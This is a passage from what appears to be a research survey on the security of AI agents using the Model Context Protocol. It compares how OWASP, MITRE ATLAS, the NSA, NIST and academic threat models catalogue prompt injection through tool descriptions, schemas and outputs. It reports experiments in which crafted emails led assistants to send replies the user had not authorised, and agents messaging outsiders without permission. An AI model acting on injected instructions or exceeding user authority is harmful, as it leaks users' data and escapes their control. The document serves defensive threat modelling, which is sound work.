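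Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, a request is legitimate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same evidence, and the agent has no way to check the part that is false. Because the agent sees the same thing in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both:

- chance of carrying out the attack = *p*
- chance of refusing the legitimate request = 1 − *p*

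The two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that agrees to 90% of such requests will carry out 90% of the attacks and refuse 10% of the genuine requests. If it is made more cautious, it will carry out fewer attacks but refuse more genuine requests. Better training cannot remove this trade-off, because the agent lacks the information it needs to tell attacks from genuine requests.

The result applies only where the two situations are indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem does not prove such pairs will always exist. An agent could try to tell the situations apart by asking the user, checking a signature or looking up the approval in company records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no set of checks will cover every story an attacker can invent, and they predict that unresolvable cases will become more common as agents gain autonomy. Shaikh and Montaruli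 cite the paper as an impossibility result for agents facing indirect injection, without mentioning that the situations must be indistinguishable.

The experiments show that current agents make these mistakes, but not that the mistakes are permanent. In one, an attacking model wrote emails intended to make an email assistant send a reply that the user had not authorised. The attacker had access to the assistant's standing instructions and could revise each email up to 15 times. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The best revised emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, with no further changes.

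Another experiment involved no attacker. The researchers gave agents an email thread containing one request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to message an outsider. Out of 100 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised message in six, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never sent it, and GPT-5.2 sent it in 12. Clear limits from the user removed much of the ambiguity in these tests.

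Training a model to resist injections did not give it the same judgement. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. The user had asked only for a summary, but the email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The original model replied in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. But neither model sent anything in a separate test with 4,300 human-written injections, so a good score on familiar attacks did not mean that a model would correctly handle requests that depended on the user's wishes.

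None of these experiments used hostile tool descriptions. Descriptions may be easier to handle in one respect, because they exist before the task begins and someone has time to verify the publisher and read the text. But a signature or hash cannot show whether the user wants the tool to have a particular document for the current task.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that models should learn to judge requests in context while software outside the model verifies the claims it can. *ARGUS* (2026), a defence published in the same month, also puts a check outside the agent's own judgement. It treats tool descriptions as a possible entry point for injections, and checks each proposed action that would change something before allowing or blocking it.

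Fixed limits on data can work even when the model is deceived, as they did in Lee and colleagues' WebMCP tests. But they can also block legitimate transfers, a drawback that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe. A rule that keeps invoices away from an outside service will also stop an accountant with a good reason to send one, unless someone with the authority makes an exception.

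## 2023 to 2026: what the general threat frameworks say

A company deciding which of these checks it needs often starts with a threat framework, a published catalogue of threats that security teams compare with their own systems. If the catalogue omits hostile tool descriptions, a team can work through every entry and still assume in its threat model that each server's operator can be trusted. By the end of 2023, two of the best-known catalogues covered instructions hidden in web pages and files. Neither covered tool descriptions, although OpenAI's plugin policy already banned deceptive instructions in them.

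### OWASP's list for language models

The security nonprofit OWASP is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. On 1 August 2023, it released a similar list for applications that use language models, with prompt injection in first place (OWASP, 2023). The entry already distinguished direct injections from indirect ones, which "manipulate inputs from external sources".

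OWASP (2023) published version 1.1 on 16 October. It lists websites and files as possible sources of indirect prompt injection. In one of its scenarios, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page causes the model to delete the user's email through a plugin. The entry's reading list includes the paper by Greshake and colleagues and two of Rehberger's posts about ChatGPT plugins. OWASP wrote that there was no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection within the model. It advised developers to limit the model's privileges, mark external content, and ask for the user's approval before sending or deleting email.

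The OWASP list's entry on plugins, *LLM07*, "Insecure Plugin Design", is mainly about protecting a plugin from what the model sends it. A badly designed plugin might, for example, accept a raw database command or assume that the user wrote everything it receives. In one scenario, a weather plugin lets the model supply a web address. An attacker supplies the address of their own site, and the site's text then enters the conversation. OWASP attributes this injection through a tool's output to the plugin's failure to check its input.

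None of the entry's examples involves the description that a plugin's developer writes for the model. OWASP says the entry is for people who create plugins, and covers the use of third-party plugins in a separate entry on supply chains. In its summary of that entry, OWASP warns that such plugins "can add vulnerabilities" but doesn't specify which parts of a plugin to examine.

Some omissions may be due to how OWASP compiled the list. Contributors wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting, so a threat's absence doesn't show that they had rejected it as unrealistic. However, nothing in the list would have led a developer who used it as a checklist in 2023 to read a plugin's description.

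OWASP published the 2025 edition in November 2024, the same month Anthropic released MCP. The new edition dropped the plugin entry and gave its number, LLM07, to system prompt leakage. It kept the entry on excessive agency, with advice on limiting a model's tools and permissions. Following that advice could reduce the harm from a hostile tool description, but OWASP did not give tool descriptions their own entry.

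### OWASP's lists for agents and MCP

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications, which does cover tool descriptions. It lists hidden instructions in a tool's metadata under supply-chain vulnerabilities and falsified tool descriptors under tool misuse. Microsoft used the same two categories for poisoned metadata in June 2026. OWASP's list covers instructions in retrieved content mainly under another entry, on attacks that change an agent's goals.

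A third list deals only with MCP. Its entries are labelled 2025, but in November 2026 OWASP still described the list as a beta in pilot testing, the third of five planned phases. Entry MCP03 is "Tool Poisoning", which OWASP says occurs when an adversary compromises "the tools, plugins, or their outputs" and so puts malicious or misleading material in the model's context.

That definition is broad enough to include a hostile description, since the description is part of the tool, but the summary names only outputs. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to applying the entry on the company's cloud platform, gives an example of the omitted case. A developer installs a tool advertised as a document summariser, and an instruction hidden in its metadata makes the model send private information to an outsider.

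OWASP's categories also overlap. If an attacker took over the weather server's software package and added instructions to the tool's description, the attack would be tool poisoning under MCP03, tampering with a dependency under MCP04 and prompt injection under MCP06. The overlap does little harm when a team is listing what could go wrong, but it is more of a problem when the team wants to count attacks or assign each risk to somebody, because MCP03 could apply equally to a rewritten description and a corrupted output, which need different checks.

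### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry on indirect prompt injection, created on 25 October 2023, covers malicious prompts that reach a model through "a separate data channel", such as a database or website, so it applies to most tool outputs.

On the same date, MITRE created an entry for attackers who misuse a model's plugins. It renamed this entry "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025, in a release that concentrated on agents (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The same release added "Tool Definitions", an entry about attackers who want to learn which tools an agent has. An attacker might, for instance, target an agent after discovering that it can send email. Almost six months after Invariant Labs' first demonstration, ATLAS thus listed tool definitions as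 something an attacker might read, but not as something an attacker might write.

Over the next six months, MITRE created three entries on poisoned tools and the data they retrieve:

| Entry | Date | What the attacker does, in the earlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Created 25 November 2025 | Puts malicious content where an agent's tool will retrieve it |
| AML.T0104, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Created in late January 2026 | Publishes a hostile tool for others to install or connect to |
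| AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Created 30 March 2026 | Alters a harmless tool that an agent already uses |

The first two became public slightly later. Zenity, a security company that contributed to the data-poisoning entry, places that entry in the first ATLAS update of 2026. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates the entry on publishing tools to the February update, which fits because the entries numbered immediately before and after it were created on 28 and 30 January.

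MITRE's separate catalogue of defences still has the earlier wording of AML.T0110, on a page titled *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*. The page refers to tools that an agent reaches through "Model Context Protocol (MCP) connections", and lists three ways to alter a tool: changing its parameters or description, adding hidden logic and redirecting its outputs. MITRE now covered tool descriptions, but in the same entry as altered outputs and malicious code.

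None of the ATLAS entries on poisoned tools has MCP in its title, but the text of AML.T0110 mentions the protocol by name. Some commentary is out of date, including the security company Akto's claim that ATLAS has no "MCP-named technique" and covers MCP only implicitly, through entries such as Tool Definitions. Tool Definitions does not cover poisoned descriptions.

On 30 March, MITRE also created an entry on supply-chain "rug pulls", AML.T0109. It covers an attacker who publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. A server operator who rewrites a tool description after approval would fit both this entry and the one on tool poisoning.

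### Separate entries for descriptions and outputs

MITRE (2026) has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, and the July 2026 release reorganised these entries. AML.T0110 now has three parts, which cover a tool's definition, its code and its responses. It applies whether the tool was hostile when first published or became so later. MITRE removed AML.T0104 and put an expanded version of its text in a new entry, AML.T0115.002, on publishing poisoned AI components.

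The weather tool from the opening example shows how the new categories work.

| What happens | ATLAS entry | MITRE's evidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| The operator puts instructions in the description or schema | AML.T0110.000, Definition and Instructions | Demonstrated |
| The operator's code secretly copies the user's request to an outsider | AML.T0110.001, Implementation | Realized |
| The operator returns a forecast containing instructions | AML.T0110.002, Runtime Response | Feasible |
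| A stranger submits a storm report containing instructions | AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Feasible |

The definition entry covers parameter names, schemas, annotations and examples as well as the description field, and so includes the places Kosman tested in Cursor. In the same entry, MITRE explains tool shadowing and notes that a poisoned tool may influence an agent that never calls it. But MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, an entry about how an attack begins, describes a victim who invokes the tool.

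The storm report fits the catalogue better than it did before July, because the new text includes third-party data services. The earlier text, preserved in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, required the attacker to place content "on a victim's system". A report submitted to an outside weather service would not have met that condition.

MITRE distinguishes the last two rows of the table by who is responsible for the hostile text. If the tool only retrieves the text, the attack is data poisoning, but if the tool's operator deliberately adds it to the response, the attack is tool poisoning. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a company could keep an honest weather service and filter its storm reports, but would want to disconnect a hostile one. It is harder to apply during an investigation, because the text may look the same in the agent's log in both cases, and an investigator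 would need evidence from the weather service to tell which attack occurred.

Text that arrives through a public-facing system such as email may also count as "Prompt Infiltration", and text that an agent reads directly from the attacker's website may count as "Drive-by Compromise". Ordinary malware packaged as an agent tool may not count as tool poisoning if it does not alter how the tool operates. This would probably exclude the fake PostgreSQL server that ran its code during installation.

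The ratings in the table describe the published evidence for an attack, not its severity. MITRE defines "feasible" as shown to work in research, "demonstrated" as effective in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" as used by an attacker in a real incident. The rating for malicious code is based on the postmark-mcp case, which MITRE cites. The rating for definitions is lower, which fits the lack of any publicly confirmed theft through a tool description.

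A reader who checks only the main AML.T0110 entry could miss this difference, because MITRE rates tool poisoning as a whole "realized". A security team might conclude that attackers have already stolen data through tool descriptions, when the documented incident involved a line of code. MITRE's supply-chain entry *AI Agent Tool* has the same ambiguity. It reports that adversaries have used a "poisoned MCP server" to steal private data, citing Koi's account of the same package.

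The "feasible" rating for AML.T0099 looks low, because Invariant Labs had shown in a realistic set-up that an agent could leak data after reading a GitHub issue. MITRE may have counted that kind of evidence under other entries, since it rates both indirect prompt injection and infiltration through public-facing applications as "demonstrated".

### The defences listed beside the attacks

ATLAS includes mitigations as well as attacks, and several of its mitigations for agents address tool calls and outputs. AML.M0033 recommends validating the inputs and outputs of tools and data sources, including removing possible injections. AML.M0020, which covers guardrails (automated checks around a model), advises developers to validate tool calls before they run and tool outputs before the model reads them. Neither mentions checking a tool's definition when the host loads it.

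AML.M0030 is harder to adapt to tool descriptions. It recommends restricting an agent's use of tools once untrusted data enters the context, for example by requiring the user to confirm each call. That works for an email that arrives halfway through a task, but a tool's description is often in the context from the start. If the host treated descriptions from outside servers as untrusted, the restriction would apply throughout every conversation that included one. The restriction would not protect against a hostile description that the host trusted.

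Other mitigations do not depend on where an instruction came from. MITRE recommends giving tools only the permissions they need, isolating them from one another and asking a person to approve actions with serious consequences. These measures could limit the damage from injection through either tool descriptions or tool outputs, but they would work less well against tool shadowing, where the agent misuses a tool it legitimately needs.

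MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, is meant to link attacks to defences systematically. It does this through artifacts, which are things such as files or network traffic that an attack affects and a defender can inspect. If an attack alters a file, for instance, D3FEND can point to methods for checking files. It cannot infer a defence without an artifact.

In late August 2026, D3FEND carried five ATLAS entries on poisoned tools and their data. The page for each one said that no artifacts had been defined "(yet)" and invited contributions. On 24 August, the tool-poisoning page still had the wording that MITRE had replaced in July. On 26 August, D3FEND still listed *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, although ATLAS no longer had that entry.

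Because of the missing links, a team relying on D3FEND to get from tool poisoning to a suitable check would have found nothing, although ATLAS has its own list of defences. A stored copy of a tool's definition would be an obvious artifact to add to D3FEND, because that is what pinning and signing protect.

MITRE is also developing ways for organisations to rehearse attacks on AI systems. Its initial scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbots, and it planned to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for simulating attacks. A similar exercise with a hostile tool description would let a company test whether its staff notice a changed definition.

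### The NSA's guidance on MCP

The May 2026 guidance from the NSA is advice for organisations that use MCP, not a catalogue of attacks. It groups its concerns under eight headings:

1. Access control
2. Insecure handling of structured data
3. Poor approval workflows
4. Security of tokens and sessions
5. Misconfiguration and poor implementation
6. Inconsistent behaviour
7. Poor or missing audit logs
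8. Denial of service

None of these headings names tool descriptions, but two of the sections cover closely related risks. The section on structured data warns that comments or prompts inside MCP messages can enable injection, and the section on approval covers servers that change after a user has accepted them.

Tool descriptions appear explicitly in the examples that follow the eight headings, though not in the headings themselves. The NSA recounts Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration and attributes it to the hostile server's tool descriptions. It also mentions manipulated tool metadata in an example about one agent's output misleading another, and calls the risk from descriptors, outputs and shared context systemic.

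The NSA's account of the GitHub demonstration is less accurate. It attributes the leak to broad permissions that allowed "malicious or compromised tools" to read private repositories. The permissions did matter, but the tools in that experiment were neither malicious nor compromised, so checking the GitHub server for signs of compromise would not have prevented the leak.

The recommendations cover tool outputs much more directly than tool descriptions. The NSA tells organisations never to trust a tool's output implicitly, even when they have vetted the tool. It recommends checking each output's length and searching it for prohibited keywords and indirect injections before passing it on. The recommendations include no equivalent advice to inspect a description before the model reads it, or to compare it with the approved version.

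Some of the general advice would still help. The NSA recommends a strict code audit for MCP servers, which could include their tool descriptions. It also advises caution about discovering tools dynamically unless organisations can verify the tools' origin or authorisation. An outgoing filter could stop stolen data from leaving, whatever caused the agent to send it. The NSA also suggests signing MCP messages, which carry tool descriptions, but as with signed definitions, a hostile server operator could sign a malicious description.

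The NSA advises organisations to log every use of a tool or model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Investigators would also need the tool description that caused an agent to send data, and such a log might not preserve it.

### NIST and MAESTRO

NIST covered indirect prompt injection in the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The current edition dates from March 2025, just before Invariant Labs published its first notification. A server operator who writes a tool description has what NIST calls resource control, since the model reads that text while it works. But NIST does not list tool descriptions as a separate route, so a team would have to recognise that an approved tool's description is a resource an attacker might control.

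The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO in February 2025. MAESTRO is mainly a method for building threat models of AI agents, rather than a list of attacks. It divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the marketplace or business setting where agents operate. A team looks for threats in each layer, then for threats that cross layers.

A hostile tool description fits the second step because it starts with an outside supplier, passes through the agent framework and affects the model's decisions. MAESTRO also lists inaccurate descriptions of an agent's capabilities, but as something that misleads the people who choose the agent, not as instructions to a model. Finding tool-description injection with MAESTRO therefore depends largely on tracing the description's path through the layers.

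### How long each route took

OWASP included indirect injection about six months after Greshake and colleagues described it in February 2023, and MITRE followed nearly three months later. Both took longer to cover tool descriptions. OWASP put them in its agentic list about eight months after Invariant Labs' demonstration in April 2025, and MITRE created an entry that mentioned them almost exactly a year after the demonstration. Both delays exceed two years if counted from Iqbal and colleagues' 2023 work on ChatGPT plugins.

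The delay is partly understandable, because few people outside OpenAI's plugin store had to handle tool descriptions written by strangers until MCP became popular. Defences have also lagged behind the lists of attacks. Frameworks that now name hostile descriptions often still give their most specific advice about the calls an agent makes or the outputs it receives.

| Framework | Tool outputs | Tool descriptions | Status or later change | Closest matching defence |
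|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language models | August 2023, as external sources | No separate entry | 2025 edition dropped the plugin entry | Limited privileges, marked external content and user approval |
| OWASP, agents | December 2025 | December 2025, under tool misuse and supply chain | Published list | Supply-chain checks and limits on tools |
| OWASP, MCP | Named in the MCP03 summary | Implied by "tools" in the MCP03 summary | Still in beta in November 2026 | Logs of tool calls and changes to context |
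| MITRE ATLAS | October 2023, as indirect injection | March 2026, in AML.T0110 | Separate entries for definitions and responses since July 2026 | Validation of calls and outputs; no artifacts in D3FEND in August 2026 |
| NSA guidance | May 2026 | May 2026, in examples only | Version 1.0, which predates the July MCP specification | Output filtering, with no specific check on descriptions |
| NIST taxonomy | January 2024, as indirect injection | Covered only by the broad idea of resource control | Current edition from March 2025 | General measures against indirect injection |
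| MAESTRO | February 2025, if the team identifies them | Same | Predates the MCP demonstrations | Depends on the threats the team finds |

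## 2025 to 2026: threat models written for MCP, and what they leave out

The general frameworks cover MCP under broad categories such as supply-chain attacks and tool misuse. From March 2025, research teams wrote threat models for the protocol itself, organised around its hosts, servers, tool definitions and results. Most of these models list hostile tool descriptions as a threat, but they differ on which part of the system the attack belongs to, how severe it is and who should stop it.

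### How researchers divided up the threats

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote the earliest of these models, a survey called *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Landscape, Security Threats, and Future Research Directions*. Its counts of available servers date from 27 March 2025, five days before Invariant Labs published its first notification. The researchers followed a server through its life and listed three risks at each stage:

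- Creation: servers with deceptive names, tampered installers and hidden malicious code.
- Operation: tools with clashing names, clashing typed commands and code that escapes its sandbox.
- Update: permissions that outlive an update, a return to old vulnerable versions and settings that drift over time.

None of the nine entries is dedicated to hostile tool descriptions, which come up only in the passage on clashing names. There, Hou and colleagues report their own experiment, in which a client was more likely to choose a tool if its description included an instruction to prioritise it, even if the tool worked less well than the alternative. They give no success rates, but they call for ways to detect deceptive descriptions. Hou and colleagues later expanded the survey, and the February 2026 version that Shaikh and Montaruli cite distinguishes four types of attacker.

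In April 2025, Narajala and Habler's *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* applied STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft developed in the 1990s. To use it, a team draws its system as a diagram of components and data flows, then asks which of six things could go wrong at each point.

| Threat | Meaning | Example with the weather tool |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as somebody else | A fake server uses the weather service's name |
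| Tampering | Altering data or code | An intruder rewrites the tool's description |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The operator denies the change, and nobody kept a copy |
| Information disclosure | Exposing private data | The user's location reaches an outsider |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of requests stops the tool from answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | The weather tool's text makes the agent use the email tool |

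In March 2026, Huang and colleagues used the threats Narajala and Habler had identified as a starting point for their own model. The part on the host application relies only on that earlier work and has two entries: weaknesses in the AI model and compromise of the host machine. Neither mentions text that the host accepts from a server. Narajala and Habler addressed that problem soon after their earlier work, as two of the three researchers behind ETDI, the 2025 proposal for protecting tool definitions.

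Huang and colleagues added threats from OWASP's list for language models, a list of 25 MCP vulnerabilities by the security company Adversa AI, and documents on the OAuth login system. Their threat model has 57 threats in five components: ten for the host and client, 13 for the language model, 19 for the server, ten for data stores and tools, and five for the authorisation server, which issues access tokens. The OWASP entries come from an old edition, so the threat model still includes insecure plugin design, which OWASP dropped in November 2024.

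Dividing threats by component separates closely related attacks. Huang and colleagues list tool poisoning under data stores and tools, list schema poisoning and changes after approval under the server, and list "advanced" tool poisoning under the model. A developer who read only the host entries would find none of these attacks, although the host could check tool descriptions.

Shen and colleagues built MCP-38, also published in March 2026, from the specification. They examined the user's approval screens, the client, the protocol's messages and the server, and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust in each. They compared the threats they found with existing frameworks, removed any threats without documented evidence, and grouped the remaining 38 by the kind of remedy each needs. Hostile descriptions, for instance, are grouped with the threats that are remedied by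 checking and cleaning tool definitions.

The grouping does not always work, because it separates two threats that are hard to tell apart. MCP-12, "Resource Content Poisoning", covers instructions in files and web pages that tools return. MCP-20, indirect prompt injection, covers instructions in outside data that an agent consumes through tools. Shen and colleagues had a rule for merging threats with the same cause and point of attack, yet they put these two in different groups. The recommended defence is to check tool definitions for one group and to isolate untrusted text in the host for the other.

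In April 2026, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues published *MCP-DPT*, which sorts attacks by where responsibility for stopping them lies: with the model's provider, the host, the client software, the server, the network connection or the registries that distribute servers. The paper gives each attack a primary defence, at the earliest point where somebody has enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary defence in case the first fails. It describes 49 attacks in detail.

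Shaikh and Montaruli, whose experiments appeared in November, classified attacks by mechanism, separating those that have different root causes or enter through different parts of the protocol. They combined earlier lists in this way into 25 classes, and call seven of them entirely new and four partly new. Two of the seven look less new because, in spring 2025, Invariant Labs had already shown one tool's description changing the use of another tool, and Trail of Bits had shown a description that took effect only when a certain phrase appeared.

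Shaikh and Montaruli also matched their classes to CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Eleven of the 25 classes fall under CWE-74, the general category for injection. These eleven include instructions in a tool's description, schema and output, so a bug tracker that records only the CWE number would not distinguish between them.

| Model | Threats sorted by | Instructions in a description | Instructions in retrieved content | Change after approval |
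|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, March 2025 | Stage of the server's life | Mentioned under clashing tool names | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Huang and colleagues | Component | Tool poisoning | Resource content poisoning | Rug pull attack |
| Shen and colleagues | Remedy | MCP-10 | MCP-12 and MCP-20 | MCP-16 |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Mechanism | P1 | P6 and P14 | P8 |

### How tool poisoning scored 46.5

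STRIDE helps a team find threats but does not rank them. To rank them, Huang and colleagues used DREAD, another Microsoft method, which scores each threat from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, for a total out of 50. They rate a total of 40 or more as critical, 25 to 39 as high, 11 to 24 as medium and below 11 as low.

Tool poisoning scored 46.5 and "advanced" tool poisoning 21.5:

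| Factor | Tool poisoning | "Advanced" tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 10: destruction of data or loss of the system | 8: exposure of non-sensitive personal data |
| Reproducibility | 7.5: easy | 5: complex |
| Exploitability | 9: needs web proxy software | 2.5: needs advanced programming and networking skills |
| Affected users | 10: all | 6: few |
| Discoverability | 10: easy to discover | 0: hard to discover |
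| Total | 46.5, critical | 21.5, medium |

Discoverability accounts for ten of the 25 points between them. A publicly known threat scores 8 on Huang and colleagues' scale. Kosman had described "advanced tool poisoning" on CyberArk's public blog in May 2025, so a score of 8 would be easy to defend. That score would raise the total to 29.5 and the rating from medium to high.

It is also unclear what the lower score refers to. Kosman used the term for attacks through a tool's output. Huang and colleagues define it as using "adversarial examples and context manipulation" to change how a model understands tools, which could cover attacks through descriptions or outputs. A reader who assumed Kosman's meaning would conclude that hostile outputs are less than half as serious as hostile descriptions, but in MCP Security Bench, instructions in descriptions and in retrieved data succeeded about equally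 often on average.

The higher score is also debatable. Most published demonstrations of tool poisoning involved stealing or redirecting data, and information disclosure scores 5 for damage on this scale. Using that damage score would bring tool poisoning's total to 41.5, which is still critical. If a scorer also decided that the attack would reach only the few users who had installed a particular server, the total would fall to 37.5, which is high rather than critical.

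Some other scores conflict with published results. Huang and colleagues gave a reproducibility score of 0, meaning "difficult or impossible", to preference manipulation, in which a tool biases the model's choices. But Hou and colleagues had produced such an effect with tool descriptions, and Nestaas and colleagues had measured one in 2024. Huang and colleagues also gave a 0 to data theft across repositories, ten months after Invariant Labs demonstrated it on GitHub.

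One problem is that the scale suits websites better than agents. Its exploitability levels describe what an attacker needs, from advanced skills through ready-made tools and web proxies to an ordinary browser. Someone who writes a hostile tool description needs a server and some text, which matches none of these levels.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective and may be biased. To limit this, they based many of the scores on the severity ratings in Adversa AI's list, so agreement between their scores and those ratings is not independent confirmation.

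The scores explain why the team chose to test tool poisoning, although it came third, behind prompt injection at 50 and command injection at 47.5. The results of those tests do not depend on the scores. A company could also use the table as a draft and rescore each threat for its own system, since a server with access to payroll deserves a different damage score from one that reports the weather. The totals do not measure how likely an attack is, because none of the five factors covers how often attackers try. Nor does a score of 46.5 mean that tool poisoning is about twice as likely or twice as harmful as a threat that scores 21.5.

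### MCP-38's evidence and its claim of a gap

Shen and colleagues kept a threat only if somebody had documented its successful use, in a laboratory or in the real world. They drew on a vulnerability database, security advisories, research demonstrations and reports from MCP server registries. Requiring documented use helps keep out attacks that nobody can carry out, but it also means that MCP-38 cannot anticipate much. It would omit a threat to a new feature of the protocol until somebody had demonstrated it, although a company adopting the feature would want to consider the threat before then.

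The rule makes MCP-38 depend on a careful reading of the evidence, and in one important case MCP-38 overstates it. It says that "attackers" planted malicious files in public GitHub repositories in early 2025, and counts the case as confirmed in production. Invariant Labs ran the corresponding demonstration in repositories that its researchers had set up themselves, so the case meets the rule as a laboratory result but is not evidence of a real attack.

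MCP-38 also refers to "community-reported" cases of poisoned descriptions in two registries, Smithery and Glama, but its references lead to the registries' own sites and identify no particular server, date or report. Documented cases would be valuable because there is little public evidence of attackers using this route. For four other threats, including approval fatigue, the main definitions table gives only an OWASP list as the primary source. That list shows that OWASP recognised the threats, but not that anyone had carried them out.

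Shen and colleagues argue that no existing framework could describe MCP's threats precisely. Their coverage table compares MCP-38 with OWASP's lists for language models and agents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and MITRE ATT&CK. ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, covering actions such as opening files and connecting to networks. They found that a poisoned tool description could be classified under ATT&CK only as a supply-chain compromise, which does not explain how the attack works.

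That is a fair criticism of ATT&CK, but the table has no row for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, even though Shen and colleagues mention ATLAS techniques in their entry on stolen credentials. By early 2026, ATLAS had entries for indirect prompt injection, poisoned tool data and the publication of poisoned tools. The NIST comparison similarly uses the AI Risk Management Framework, which is a guide to governance, and omits NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks on AI, which covers indirect prompt injection.

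The table therefore overstates the gap, though a narrower claim would have been sound. When Shen and colleagues were writing, ATLAS had no entry devoted to instructions in a tool's description, and it did not add one until July 2026. MCP-38 also separated the description from the rest of the schema before ATLAS did.

Their comparison with OWASP is also inconsistent. They list changes after approval among three threats with "no OWASP analogue", yet their mapping places all three in OWASP categories. The mapping puts hostile descriptions under supply-chain vulnerabilities and hostile schema fields under data and model poisoning. A company starting from OWASP's categories might therefore assign the two to different teams, even though the same check could cover both.

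### Why researchers modelled descriptions late

No study has measured why tool descriptions received so little attention before 2025, so the reasons must be inferred from what researchers assumed and chose to study. The simplest explanation is that MCP was new. Hou and colleagues wrote in spring 2025 that it was "still largely unexplored in academia", which was reasonable for a protocol four months old. MCP's newness explains the lack of MCP-specific threat models, but not the neglect of descriptions in general, because Iqbal and colleagues had listed malicious plugin descriptions in 2023.

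The benchmarks of 2024 probably had a more lasting effect. InjecAgent and AgentDojo were built on the assumption that tool definitions are honest, so they produced many results on tool outputs and none on hostile descriptions. Later taxonomies drew heavily on published attacks. Rostamzadeh and colleagues collected theirs partly from benchmarks, and Shen and colleagues required documented evidence. An attack route missing from the benchmarks was therefore less likely to enter a threat model built this way until someone demonstrated it separately.

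Many people also regarded descriptions as configuration, settings that a system's owner chooses and trusts. Hou and colleagues treated a server's own description, like its name and version, as information that helps clients identify the server. When deepset rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report in 2026, it used the phrase "trusted configuration behavior". This view can mislead a STRIDE exercise in particular, because a team that draws the description as part of the system, rather than as data arriving from outside, has no reason to ask who might tamper with it.

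According to Huang and colleagues, early security research on MCP focused on server code. Their examples include tools for finding vulnerabilities and misused cryptography. Such work treats the server as the thing to protect, but when a tool description is hostile, the server is the attacker and the host is the victim. Hasan and colleagues did consider descriptions in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (June 2025), which examined 1,899 open-source servers for signs of tool poisoning as well as ordinary flaws.

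Of these explanations, the assumption that tool descriptions are trustworthy seems the strongest. It shaped the 2024 benchmarks and was still common when MCP was no longer new.

Researchers no longer neglect MCP's security. Chu found seven peer-reviewed papers on the subject by April 2026, and the MCPTox and MCP Security Bench studies have since appeared in the proceedings of major AI conferences. Claims to be first deserve caution. *Systematization of Knowledge* (December 2025), which separates deliberate attacks from accidental failures by agents, describes itself as the first academic survey to systematise MCP's risks, but Hou and colleagues had published theirs about nine months earlier. Huang and colleagues call the security of MCP applications "largely unexplored", but cite one earlier study that tested three applications and another that tested four.

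### Gaps that remain

Researchers still disagree about whether a threat model should trust the server. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for finding tools that could carry injected text from outside sources to a model. It assumes that every server is benign and every description truthful, so malicious servers are out of scope. Under those assumptions, the method flagged 94 of the 95 tools that the researchers confirmed as vulnerable, using only the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. A simpler AI-based method found 81.

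The assumption matters because the analysis treats descriptions as evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16%) offered a remote connection but neither a downloadable package nor a link to source code. The method is useful for those servers because outsiders can't compare their descriptions with their code, but for the same reason its central assumption goes unchecked. Huang and colleagues, and Shaikh and Montaruli, instead assume that the server is hostile. A company needs both kinds of model, because passing one kind of review is weak evidence of passing the other.

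Most of the threat models now cover tools that change after approval, but the evidence on such changes is limited. Chu sorts attacks by when they take effect, and reports that none of the benchmarks in the survey tests harm that builds up across sessions. Even this scheme would miss some changes to tool descriptions, because Chu counts an attack as crossing sessions only if something is written to the agent's memory, and a server operator can change a description without writing to it.

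Shaikh and Montaruli's experiments do not fill this gap. No set-up fetched the list of tools twice in a session, so an agent could not encounter a changed description partway through its work. The scenarios for change notices and newly registered tools only tested whether a model believed text that mentioned those features, without running the features themselves. The resulting success rates, 10.0% and 3.8%, give little indication of how an application would handle a real change.

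Kosman showed in 2025 that parts of a tool's schema other than its description can influence a model, and schema poisoning appears in both MCP-38 and the threat model by Huang and colleagues. Tests and defences still concentrate on the description. Shaikh and Montaruli aimed most of their scenarios at the description because every agent framework they tested exposes it and it has the most prior evidence. Attacks in their main tool-poisoning class succeeded 27.2% of the time.

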